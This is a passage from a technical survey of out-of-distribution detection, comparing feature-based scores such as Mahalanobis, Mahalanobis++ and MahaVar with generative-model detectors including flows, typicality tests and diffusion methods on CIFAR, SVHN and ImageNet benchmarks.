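| Most relevant quarter (SNN) | 31.25% | 90.76% |

Most of the gain comes from keeping the features the network learns to rely on, rather than from using fewer features. Keeping a random quarter lowered FPR95 by only 5 of the 16 points and did not improve AUROC. Keeping the least relevant quarter did much worse than using the full set.

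Even the 5 points may have little to do with dimension. Leaving out random features during training resembles dropout, which can change what a network learns. By the paper's formula, the KNN detector still measures distances between full feature vectors, which have 342 entries with or without SNN. Subspace training may concentrate the useful information in fewer directions, but the error term in the theorem can't account for the size of the gain. At the $k=20$ used in this experiment, reducing the effective dimension from 342 to 85 would lower the error term only from 0.98 to 0.91.

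The Mahalanobis score benefited less consistently from the same training. Its FPR95 fell by about 10 points on CIFAR-10 but by less than 2 on CIFAR-100, where KNN's fell by 16. Training otherwise identical networks with feature vectors of different lengths would test the effect of dimension more directly.

### Estimating a covariance matrix

The Mahalanobis score also requires estimating the covariance of every pair of features, which is about 2.1 million numbers for 2,048 features. With fewer training images than features, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the score is undefined. With only slightly more images than features, the inverse exists but is a very inaccurate estimate.

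Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, used simulated Gaussian data to measure how the number of training points affects the distances. They fitted a covariance matrix to the training points and computed the distances of new points from the same distribution. In 2,000 dimensions, the true distance of such points from the centre averages about 45. With 5,000 training points, the computed distances were so much larger that the detector could flag a point as unknown only if its distance exceeded 62. With 20,000 training points, this threshold fell to 50.

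They also moved the unknown points away from the centre by a fixed shift $r$. At $r=32$ the fitted model separated them easily, but at $r=8$ with 5,000 training points the two groups overlapped heavily. Random matrix theory gives a good approximation to the cost of the estimation error: it multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by $\sqrt{1-d/n}$. The average gap between familiar and unknown points then equals one standard deviation of the noise when the shift is

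$$r \approx \left(\frac{2d}{1-d/n}\right)^{1/4}.$$

For 2,000 dimensions, this gives:

| Training points | Shift equal to one standard deviation of noise |
|---:|---:|
| 2,100 | 17.0 |
| 5,000 | 9.0 |
| 50,000 | 8.0 |
| Covariance known exactly | 8.0 |

The error is severe when points barely outnumber dimensions and almost disappears at 25 points per dimension. Most of the overlap at $r=8$ comes from noise that would remain even with a perfect covariance matrix.

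After correcting for the number of test points, Maciejewski and colleagues' results correspond to an AUROC of about 71% with 5,000 training points and 75% with 50,000. Exact knowledge of the covariance would give about 76%. The published figures make the benefit of more data look larger because they measure separation with Welch's t-statistic, which rose from 39 to 154. That statistic grows with the square root of the number of test points, which also rose tenfold.

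*Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2021), an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows the extreme case in a simulation with 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 training points per class. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 50%, while the local outlier factor (LOF) stayed above 80%. LOF compares the density of points around an image with the density around its neighbours, and needs no covariance matrix. The simulation suits LOF well because all features were uncorrelated and had the same variance, so plain distance was already the right measure.

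The difference was much smaller on real features. Szyc and colleagues used ImageNet photographs as the known images and photographs from other ImageNet classes as the unknown ones. With a ResNet-101, LOF had an AUROC of 94.2% and Mahalanobis had 93.7%. With an EfficientNet, both had 98.1%.

The standard Mahalanobis score avoids most of the estimation error by using one covariance matrix for all classes. CIFAR-10 provides 50,000 images for estimating the covariance of 512 features, or about 100 per feature. ImageNet-1K provides about 1.2 million images for 2,048 features, or nearly 600 per feature. The covariance estimate should therefore be better on ImageNet-1K, even though the score does worse there. A separate matrix for each class would be harder to estimate, since an ImageNet-1K class has only about 1,200 images, fewer than the number of features.

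Results on real CIFAR-10 features also fit the estimation-error explanation poorly. Maciejewski and colleagues used a ResNet-101 with 2,048 features and CIFAR-100 as the unknown images. Distance scores reached an AUROC of 78.2% with a shared covariance matrix estimated from all 50,000 images, and 85.9% with separate matrices each estimated from only 5,000. Plain Euclidean distance, which uses no covariance matrix, reached 87.4%. On SVHN, however, the shared matrix did slightly better than separate ones, and no method was best on every dataset.

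### Dividing by the length of the feature vector

In early tests on ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis score often did worse than MSP. Müller and Hein trace much of this to variation in the length of feature vectors, which lets out-of-distribution images with short vectors pass as in-distribution. Their method, Mahalanobis++, keeps the same number of features but divides each feature vector by its length before computing the class averages, the covariance and the distances.

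Across 44 publicly available ImageNet-1K classifiers and five sets of unknown images, Mahalanobis++ lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. It was the best of all the methods on 30 classifiers and improved on the plain Mahalanobis score on all but three. Two of those three were vision transformers whose feature lengths already behaved much as the Gaussian model predicts.

Several checks support their explanation. When they lengthened the feature vectors of unknown images, the plain score detected more of those images, and when they shortened the vectors, it detected fewer. In the SwinV2-B transformer, normalising the length lowered a measure of how far the classes' variances depart from the shared covariance, from 0.26 to 0.12. Normalising also fixed a failure on artificial images, such as solid black ones, which produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors. With a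 SwinV2 network, the plain score failed on 10 of 17 sets of such images, and Mahalanobis++ failed on none.

Five of the 44 classifiers are versions of the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with 768 features each but different pretraining. The plain score's FPR95 on them ranged from 25.7% to 54.2%. With normalised features, the range narrowed to 27.5% to 38.2%. Because all five have the same number of features, that number can't explain the large differences before normalisation or the improvement after it.

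Four of the classifiers share a training recipe but differ in size. These are their FPR95 figures:

| Vision transformer | Features | Accuracy | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | KNN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tiny | 192 | 75.5% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 76.2% |
| Small | 384 | 81.4% | 36.7% | 31.7% | 55.6% |
| Base | 768 | 84.5% | 25.7% | 28.3% | 54.3% |
| Large | 1,024 | 85.8% | 21.0% | 23.9% | 50.6% |

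All three scores improve as the feature vector gets longer. The larger networks are also more accurate and have better features in other ways, so the table does not show that length itself helps. But if lengthening the vector from 192 to 1,024 features does any harm, those other improvements outweigh it.

Higher dimension might still worsen the problem of uneven feature-vector lengths, because noise from random changes of scale grows faster with dimension than ordinary noise does. In that case, dimension would amplify the problem without causing it. Normalising the vectors' lengths removes the noise from scale changes, so fixing the problem would not require reducing the number of dimensions.

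Full normalisation is not always the best choice. Janiak and colleagues divide each feature vector by its length raised to a power $\beta$:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}.$$

Setting $\beta=0$ gives the plain score and $\beta=1$ gives Mahalanobis++. Choosing $\beta$ using only in-distribution images usually beats both fixed settings. The two properties that best track performance across the networks tested are how variance is distributed among directions within a class and the local intrinsic dimension.

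### Distances to all the other classes

*MahaVar* extends Mahalanobis++ with the distances to all the other classes. A familiar image tends to be close to one class and about equally far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot. An unknown image is more often at a middling distance from everything. For example, distances of 2, 10, 10 and 10 have a variance of 12, while 7, 9, 9 and 9 have a variance of 0.75. With $d_c(x)$ for the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, computed from normalised features, the score is

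$$S_{\text{MahaVar}}(x) = -\min_c d_c(x) + \alpha \operatorname{Var}_c\left[d_c(x)\right].$$

The weight $\alpha$ requires a validation set that includes some unknown images. Average AUROC improved in all three settings:

| Known classes | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.12% | 90.80% | 91.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.85% | 82.75% | 83.80% |
| ImageNet-1K | 80.24% | 87.75% | 88.64% |

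The CIFAR results come from ResNet-18 networks with 512 features, and the ImageNet-1K results are averages over three networks with 768 to 2,048 features. Normalisation contributes much more to detection than the variance term, which alone has an AUROC of only 59.91% on ImageNet-1K.

Despite its early weakness on ImageNet-1K, the plain score was worst in the table on CIFAR-100, with 512 features, where normalisation also helped most. Müller and Hein suspected that uneven lengths matter less at small scale, but in their own tests normalisation lowered the average FPR95 by 8.4 points on CIFAR-100, slightly more than on ImageNet-1K. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1K, AUROC falls by 8 points for the plain score and by 3 for Mahalanobis++. The two transformers in the ImageNet-1K average may explain part of that smaller decline, but for the ResNet-50 alone, the Mahalanobis++ decline is still less than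 4 points.

Fixing the scale of the features evidently does not solve near-OOD detection, where unknown classes resemble known ones. *MahaVar* reports an average FPR95 of 59% on NINCO even after this correction.

### More classes than features

Neural collapse, in which each class's features cluster tightly around their mean and the class means are evenly spread, requires at least $C-1$ feature dimensions for $C$ classes. A ResNet-18 has 512 feature dimensions, far more than the 9 required for CIFAR-10. A standard ViT-B has only 768, fewer than the 999 required for ImageNet-1K.

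The variance term in *MahaVar* relies on this arrangement, and its benefit was smallest on the network with the fewest features. It raised AUROC by 1.19 points on a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, by 1.20 on a Swin-B with 1,024, and by only 0.30 on a ViT-B with 768. Three networks with different designs are weak evidence that the benefit depends on the number of features, though the paper suggests using at least about as many features as classes.

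Mahalanobis++ performed about as well on the ViT-B, with an AUROC of 87.90%, as on the ResNet-50 (87.05%) and the Swin-B (88.29%). This may be because a network can have somewhat more classes than features without crowding the classes much. A thousand directions chosen at random in 768 dimensions would typically be within a few degrees of right angles to one another, and even the closest pair would be about 80 degrees apart.

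The condition for MahaVar's theoretical guarantee also becomes stricter as the number of classes grows. The paper proves that familiar images have higher variance than an unknown image whose features have a small enough cosine similarity to every class mean. With perfect collapse, the absolute value of each similarity must be below $1/\sqrt{C-1}$, which is 0.33 for 10 classes but 0.032 for 1,000. Even a random direction in 2,048 dimensions would usually exceed the second limit, because its largest similarity to any of 1,000 class means would be about 0.08. The condition is therefore easy to satisfy on CIFAR-10, but the guarantee is of little use on ImageNet-1K, where the evidence for the score is the measured improvement.

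Researchers disagree about whether collapse helps detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites Haas and colleagues' finding that features close to collapse separate unknown images poorly, and that normalising their length partly corrects this. Müller and Hein, however, say that work by Haas and colleagues suggests early collapse may help. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a more direct test, in which Harun and colleagues controlled the degree of collapse during training. Stronger collapse improved detection but made the features less useful for new datasets. That fits the group's earlier suggestion that detectors do well on CIFAR because its classes form tight clusters.

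The effect of collapse may depend on the score. In their benchmark, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores based on class means or decision boundaries did better on more collapsed networks, while other kinds did better on less collapsed ones. Using data from VGG-13 networks, they trained a simple model to recommend detectors from measurements of collapse alone, then applied it to ResNet-18 networks. Its recommendations cut the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80% compared with always using the best single detector.

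### Discarding directions with PCA

If many features are noise, one remedy is to remove some of them. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which training features vary most, and a detector can then ignore the others. This works only if the discarded directions contain little information about unknown images.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* tested that assumption on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with 512 features and SVHN as the unknown images. The first nine directions held about 70% of the variance within classes. Mahalanobis scores computed from all 512 directions gave an AUROC of 93.92%, compared with 88.09% for the first nine alone and 94.05% for the other 503 alone. In a similar split of the features, the first nine directions were enough to classify CIFAR-10 images with 94.1% accuracy, while the other 503 reached only 20.5%.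 The other 503 directions were therefore much more useful for detection than for classification, and keeping only the first nine would have made detection worse.

Two differences may explain why subspace training still works, even though it concentrates on features relevant to the known classes. First, KNN uses ordinary distances, so a direction with little variance hardly affects its score unless an unknown image deviates greatly along it, whereas the Mahalanobis score gives such directions extra weight. Second, subspace training changes the features themselves, while PCA only selects among those the network already has.

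Ndiour and colleagues used PCA in two ways. One detector fits a Gaussian to each class within the retained directions. The other ignores the position within those directions and measures how much of the feature vector lies outside them, called the reconstruction error. These are AUROC figures for the final features:

| Known classes | Unknown images | Mahalanobis, all directions | Gaussians after PCA | Reconstruction error |
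|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 95.1% | 95.5% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 73.6% | 81.1% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.6% | 89.4% | 92.8% |

Reducing the dimension made little difference on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it improved detection of SVHN and slightly worsened detection of LSUN. The gain on SVHN may not come from the lower dimension, because the method also replaces the shared covariance matrix with a separate one for each class. The reconstruction error, which uses only the part of the vector that PCA would discard, beat the plain Mahalanobis score in all four rows. It is less dependable in earlier layers, and in one layer of the CIFAR-10 network its AUROC on SVHN was 48.5%, no better than chance.

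Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best projection depends on the network. On convolutional networks, projecting all features onto one set of high-variance directions improved a broad range of detectors. Fine-tuned vision transformers benefited instead from a separate set of directions for each class, selected according to the network's predicted class.

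## Generative models that estimate the probability of an image

A density-based score is the logarithm of a generative model's estimate $p_\theta(x)$. It uses no class labels, so output dimension cannot affect it directly, but input dimension can because the estimate depends on every pixel value. These detectors sometimes fail badly, but whether they fail depends much more on which images the model was trained on than on the number of pixels.

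### House numbers that look more probable than the training photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues tested Glow, a type of generative model called a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible function $f$ that turns an image into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts $f$ until the vectors look like draws from a simple distribution $p_Z$, usually a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood of an image is then

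$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where the second term, the volume term, corrects for how much $f$ stretches the space around the image.

Results for these models are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values. A lower number means a more probable image.

| Training images | Familiar test images | Unknown images |
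|---|---:|---:|
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |

Glow therefore assigned higher probability to house numbers than to photographs like those it was trained on. The gap of 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 pixel values adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole range of SVHN likelihoods lies higher, so a few odd images do not explain the gap. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 6.3% for a flow on this pair of datasets, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

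The same thing happened with models trained on CelebA and ImageNet, and with two other kinds of generative model: PixelCNN, which predicts pixel values one at a time, and the variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and decodes it. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and stopping training early would not have helped either. Yet none of these models generates house numbers when it draws new images, even though it assigns them high likelihood, a mismatch called the likelihood paradox.

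The paradox depends on which dataset the model is trained on. A Glow model trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, and Kamkari and colleagues measured an AUROC of 98.7% for a flow on that task. Swapping the training and unknown datasets therefore raises AUROC from 6% to 99%, although the images still have 3,072 values each. The paradox also appears on FashionMNIST, whose images have only 784 values. The failure therefore doesn't require large images, and the number of pixels can't by itself determine whether it occurs.

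### A sum over every pixel

PixelCNN shows most plainly how pixels enter the score. It predicts each pixel value from the previous ones, so the log-likelihood is a sum with one term per value:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

An image's log-probability gives every value equal weight, whether it belongs to the object or to the sky behind it. Suppose an unfamiliar object covers a quarter of a 32×32 color image, and each of its 768 values takes one more bit than usual to encode. If the background is smoother than usual and each of its 2,304 values takes half a bit less, the whole image takes 384 fewer bits than an ordinary one, so the model assigns it a higher probability. At 224×224, the same proportions would give a difference of 18,816 bits.

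Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term, which accounted for SVHN's advantage in Glow. But when they trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, SVHN still had the higher likelihood. For this version they could approximate the difference between the two datasets with a second-order expansion around their shared average image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\log p_\theta] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\left[H\,(\Sigma_{\text{out}} - \Sigma_{\text{in}})\right].$$

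$H$ describes how the log-likelihood curves, and the $\Sigma$ matrices describe how pixel values vary in each dataset. The curvature is negative in this simplified version of Glow, and SVHN varies less than CIFAR-10 in all three colour channels, so the formula gives SVHN the higher likelihood regardless of the learned weights. Nalisnick and colleagues describe SVHN as "inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and a smaller variance. This account predicts that pulling pixel values towards mid-grey will make both datasets more probable, and they confirmed that it does. However, the expansion is crude, and the derivation applies only to the simplified Glow.

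To see the effect of extra pixels under this explanation, suppose familiar images have independent Gaussian pixel values with a variance of 1, and the model has learned that distribution perfectly. Unknown images have the same mean but a variance of 0.9 or 1.1. The average gap in log-likelihood between the two groups grows in proportion to $d$, while its random variation grows only with $\sqrt{d}$.

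| Pixel values | AUROC if unknown variance is 0.9 | AUROC if unknown variance is 1.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 30% | 68% |
| 784 | 7% | 91% |
| 3,072 | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| 150,528 | 0% | 100% |

As the number of pixels grows, the probability score separates known from unknown images more clearly. This makes detection worse when the unknown images are less varied than the known ones, because the model then gives them higher probabilities, and better when they are more varied. In photographs, pixel values depend heavily on their neighbours, so the separation would grow more slowly as pixels are added.

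### The typical set

In this example the perfect model is badly wrong because it gives its highest score to the point of highest density, which in high dimensions is far from typical samples. The density of a $d$-dimensional standard Gaussian is highest at the origin, but a sample's squared distance from the origin averages $d$, as in Morteza and Li's model. Samples therefore lie near distance $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 for 3,072 values and 388 for 150,528. The standard deviation of that distance is only about 0.7 in both cases.

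With 3,072 values, the density at the origin is about $10^{667}$ times the density of an ordinary sample. But samples almost never land near the origin, because the region around it has far less volume than the thin shell at distance 55. That shell is the Gaussian's typical set. A distribution's typical set contains the points whose log-likelihood is close to the average for its samples.

A high-dimensional Gaussian has its highest density at the origin, but its samples almost never fall near there. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that house numbers are similar for a CIFAR-10 model, which gives them high density but almost never generates them. An all-black image fits this idea well, because it had the highest density of any input they tried on a FashionMNIST model, yet the model never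 generates one.

Their remedy is to reject images whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. The test takes a batch of $M$ images and flags it if

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_\theta(x_m) - \hat H\right| > \epsilon,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p_\theta$ over the training images. To set $\epsilon$, they draw many batches of the same size from held-out familiar images and choose the value that lets 99% of them pass. The table gives the share of unknown batches that the test flagged with Glow. It flagged at most 2% of the familiar batches in these experiments.

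| Training images | Unknown images | 2 per batch | 10 per batch | 25 per batch |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

A batch of images is much easier to judge than a single image, because averaging cancels most of the variation between images. An ordinary OOD detector has to judge one image at a time. Heng and colleagues list single-image results for the typicality test with CIFAR-10 as the known images. Its AUROC is 87.0% against SVHN, but only 54.8% against CIFAR-100.

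The test can't work when familiar and unknown images have the same average likelihood. For a Glow model trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR photographs peaked at nearly the same value, and the test could not separate them even in batches of 200. When CIFAR-10 images were the familiar ones, the test flagged batches of 150 CIFAR-100 photographs only about 20% of the time.

Glow maps images to vectors that should look Gaussian, so a detector can also check directly whether a vector lies near the $\sqrt{d}$ shell. This test did poorly too, flagging 35% of SVHN batches of 25 and none of the MNIST batches. The result does not refute typicality, because a flow does not necessarily make its vectors Gaussian, but it shows that the shell is a loose analogy for what happens in a trained model. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues,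 2020) also starts from the mismatch between typical and high-density regions and builds a different outlier test on it.

### Simple images and local texture

Serrà and colleagues argued in 2020 that the likelihood mostly reflects how complex an image is. A plain image is easy to predict pixel by pixel, so any reasonable model assigns it a high likelihood. The first experiments with Glow support this in the extreme case of a constant image, which had a higher likelihood under the CIFAR-10 model than real test photographs did (0.589 bits per dimension, compared with 3.464).

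They correct for complexity with an ordinary image compressor. If $L(x)$ is the size of the compressed file in bits, the corrected score is $\log_2 p_\theta(x) + L(x)$. A house number's high likelihood raises its score, but its small file adds little. The correction helps when the unknown images are simpler than the familiar ones. When they are more complex, the raw likelihood already ranks them correctly, and the correction raises their scores. Heng and colleagues found an extreme example with a diffusion model, a type of generative model described below. The correction raised AUROC from 9.1% to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but lowered it from 99.9% to 2.8% on SVHN against CelebA.

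Kirichenko et al. (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain why a flow would respond to simplicity. Flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, along with ways of turning images into vectors that are not specific to the training set. A smooth patch of a house number has the same local regularities as a smooth patch of sky. They tested this explanation by changing the flow's coupling layers, which use one half of the values to shift and rescale the other half, and found that they could bias the flow towards the content of the images.

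This is good evidence that architecture matters, since the training data and objective can stay the same while the architecture changes. Coupling layers can't be the full explanation, because PixelCNN and variational autoencoders don't have them and also assign higher probability to images of house numbers. Those models may learn local texture too, but that would need a separate test.

If background and texture dominate the likelihood, a second model can help to cancel them. Jie Ren and colleagues proposed a likelihood ratio in 2019:

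$$S_{\text{ratio}}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x).$$

The background model learns from randomly altered copies of the training images. The alterations destroy much of the content but preserve general statistics such as smoothness. A plain sky is about equally probable under both models, so it contributes little to the difference between their log-probabilities. The complexity correction is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as the background model. The relative Mahalanobis score applies the same subtraction to features.

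How the images are altered determines what the likelihood ratio cancels. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that training a network on altered images as stand-ins for outliers fails on some OOD datasets. Their method instead computes a likelihood ratio from a single generative model, without further training.

### Densities depend on the choice of coordinates

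Le Lan and Dinh raised a more basic objection in 2021, which is that a probability density changes when the same data are expressed in different coordinates. Suppose a pixel's brightness $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If a camera stores $y = x^2$ instead, the density becomes $1/(2\sqrt{y})$. A pixel with $x = 0.1$ now has a density of 5, and one with $x = 0.9$ has a density of 0.56. The dark pixel's density is now nine times the bright one's, although the pixels themselves have not changed.

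For images of 3,072 independent pixel values, the density ratio between an all-dark and an all-bright image would be $9^{3072}$. Better training would not fix this, because even a perfect density model would have the same problem. A likelihood ratio between two models avoids it, because the change of coordinates multiplies both models' densities for an image by the same factor, which cancels.

The argument proves that an image with a high density need not be familiar, but it does less to explain why models trained on pixel values consistently assign higher densities to simple images. Kamkari and colleagues also point out that it assumes some overlap between familiar and unknown images. If no CIFAR-10 photograph could be a house number, the true CIFAR-10 density of a house number is practically zero and remains so in any coordinates.

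### High density with almost no probability

If the true density of a house-number image is close to zero, a model that gives it a high density has estimated that density wrongly. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) defends this explanation, which it calls model misestimation, against the typical-set account. It also proves that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about which unknown distributions matter, so even a typicality test with a perfect model would need such assumptions.

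Kamkari and colleagues accept that the two kinds of image don't overlap, but doubt that a poor fit is the cause. They compared OOD images with images the model itself had generated, which it fits perfectly by definition. A flow trained on FashionMNIST still gave MNIST digits a higher likelihood than its own samples, so the mismatch between the model and real photographs can't be the full explanation.

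Their explanation is that a region can have a very high density and still hold almost no probability if it is thin enough. They illustrate this with two Gaussian clouds in three dimensions. The familiar cloud is a flat sheet, wide in two directions and thin in the third. The unknown cloud is a needle, wide in one direction and thin in two. Suppose the standard deviation is $\sigma = 1$ in the wide directions and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ in the thin ones, and the model draws from the needle once in every 10,000 samples. The density at the centre of the needle is still about ten times the density at the centre of the sheet, because the needle's small share of probability occupies a far smaller volume.

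The number of wide directions around a point is its local intrinsic dimension, which is 2 for the sheet and 1 for the needle. Each wide direction that becomes narrow multiplies the density by $\sigma/\varepsilon$. If $\sigma/\varepsilon$ were 10, unknown images with 100 fewer dimensions than the familiar ones would gain a factor of $10^{100}$ in density. A model could then give them a high density but never generate one in practice.

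This also explains the direction of the paradox. If the unknown images had more intrinsic dimensions, a high density would come with a large volume and therefore a large probability, and the model would generate such images. The explanation doesn't show why the density is high for house numbers in particular. For that, Kamkari and colleagues rely on Kirichenko et al., who attribute it to local pixel patterns that house numbers share with the training photographs. The misestimation account is also still partly right, since the model does get the density in this small region wrong. Training barely corrects the error because the region holds so little probability.

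To turn this into a detector, they estimate the local intrinsic dimension from the trained model. In a flow, they count the directions in which a small change to the vector $z$ noticeably changes the image. An image is classified as in-distribution only if both its likelihood and its intrinsic dimension are high enough. The table compares the AUROC of this dual threshold with that of earlier remedies, all on the same flows.

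| Known images | Unknown images | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 7.3% | 93.9% | 66.6% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.3% | 83.5% | 29.9% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 39.1% | 47.9% | 39.6% | 65.5% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 77.1% | 30.2% | 98.7% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.6% | 63.9% | 9.9% | 99.6% |

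In the bottom two rows, both older remedies spoil detectors that worked without them. Many papers miss this weakness because they test only the cases where likelihood fails. This comparison may understate how well the likelihood ratio performs, since it uses flows and Ren and colleagues designed the method for PixelCNN.

The dual threshold has its own advantage in the table, because the calculation uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test images at every false positive rate. A user would have to pick both thresholds without any unknown images and might do worse. The estimates of intrinsic dimension are also uncertain, because the diffusion version of the method gives very different values from established estimators. Kamkari and colleagues think detection still works because it depends only on how the estimates rank the images. All of their images were 32×32 pixels or smaller.

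### Features in place of pixels

Another way to stop background pixels from dominating is to fit the generative model to the features that a classifier extracts instead of to the pixels, as Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) did in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*. For a ResNet-50 at 224×224 pixels, this would replace 150,528 pixel values with 2,048 features. Shao et al. found that the classifier's errors tend to occur where the density of the features is low, and used low density to flag misclassified test images, deliberately altered images and out-of-distribution images.

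A single score for all three is useful for deciding when to distrust a prediction, but less useful for recognising unknown objects, because familiar images that are hard to classify can also have low density. The Mahalanobis score is a simple member of this family, but it needs class labels. Shao and colleagues' model doesn't need them, so it also suits classifiers trained with few labels. Like other feature scores, it misses any information that the classifier learned to discard.

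### What diffusion detectors measure

Most recent generative detectors use diffusion models. During training, a diffusion model receives images with various amounts of added noise and learns to predict the clean originals. It can then create an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

Diffusion models also provide a likelihood, and it has the same problem as in earlier generative models. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Heng and colleagues measured an AUROC of 9.1% and Kamkari and colleagues 6.4%. *DUO*, a later paper, reports 54.5% for the same pair with a different implementation, which is close to chance.

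A natural replacement is reconstruction error. The detector adds noise to an image, lets the model remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. A model trained on animals and vehicles ought to restore those better than house numbers. But a plain image is easy to restore, much as it is easy to predict, so the paradox can return in a new form. *DUO* proves that for an ideal denoiser trained on the familiar images, the average errors satisfy

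$$E_{\text{unknown}} - E_{\text{familiar}} = (B_{\text{unknown}} - B_{\text{familiar}}) + M.$$

Here $B$ is the lowest error that a denoiser specialised in each kind of image could reach, and $M \ge 0$ is the extra error from using the wrong denoiser on the unknown images. For example, if $B$ is 10 for photographs and 4 for house numbers, and $M$ is 3, the house numbers have an error of 7 and look more familiar than the photographs because their error is lower.

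Trained models show this pattern. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the known images and SVHN house numbers as the unknown ones, the penalty offset only 18% to 51% of the advantage SVHN gained from its lower reconstruction error. Reconstruction error alone had an AUROC of 14.8% with CIFAR-10 as the known images and 12.2% with CIFAR-100.

Heng and colleagues' method, DiffPath, scores an image without using likelihood or reconstruction. It follows the image along the path by which a diffusion model turns it into noise, usually in ten steps. At each step it records the model's noise prediction, which gives the rate of change along the path, and the difference from the previous prediction, which approximates the path's curvature. It summarises the path in six sums and computes the score with a simple density model fitted to those sums for familiar images.

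In effect, DiffPath estimates a density over six numbers instead of thousands of pixel values. Like the typicality test, it rejects values that are unusual in either direction. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a version that used only the size of the curvature had an AUROC of 96.5%. That version could not distinguish a photograph from its negative (AUROC 50.0%), because the two have mirror-image paths. The six sums, which keep the signs, reached 99.4%.

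DiffPath also does not need a model trained on the familiar images. With one diffusion model trained on CelebA, its AUROC averaged 93.1% over twelve pairs of datasets. It was only 59.0% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, so summaries of the diffusion path seem to capture style much better than content.

*DUO* keeps reconstruction error and adds a measure of sensitivity. Its detector nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how much an inner layer of the denoiser changes, and adds up the three strongest patterns of change. The paper uses a simple model to explain why this helps. In this model, familiar images lie on two parallel sheets and unknown images lie halfway between them. Heavy noise hides which sheet an image came from, so the denoiser predicts a point near the middle. Unknown images are already there, so their reconstruction error is small. But a slight nudge towards one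 sheet shifts the prediction noticeably, so their sensitivity is high.

The final score is a weighted sum of reconstruction error and sensitivity. Choosing the layer and the weights requires only familiar images, with rotated and flipped copies standing in for unknown ones. Over twelve pairs of small-image datasets, the average AUROC was 70.4% for reconstruction error alone, 85.6% for sensitivity alone and 89.7% for the combination.

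### From 32 to 256 pixels

The same paper also tests larger images, using 256×256 photographs of human faces as the known images. The table gives AUROC for two kinds of unknown image.

| Detector | What it measures | Animal faces | Microscopy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LMD | Error in filling in masked parts of the image | 48.5% | 55.2% |
| EigenScore | Uncertainty about the denoised image | 53.2% | 89.9% |
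| DiffPath | Rate of change and curvature of the path to noise | 59.3% | 99.8% |
| GEPC | Consistency of denoising when the image is transformed | 81.8% | 83.4% |
| DUO | Reconstruction error and inner sensitivity | 99.9% | 99.9% |

LMD dates from 2023, and EigenScore and GEPC from 2026. With 196,608 values per image, detection can evidently range from chance to near perfect, depending on what the detector measures. However, this task is much easier than recognising that an object belongs to none of the thousand classes in ImageNet-1K, because the known images are a narrow set, all of human faces, and none of the unknown images contains a face.

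*DUO* includes results at three image sizes, shown here as average AUROC:

| Detector | 32×32, twelve pairs | 64×64, ImageNet | 256×256, human faces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LMD | 77.1% | 69.3% | 51.9% |
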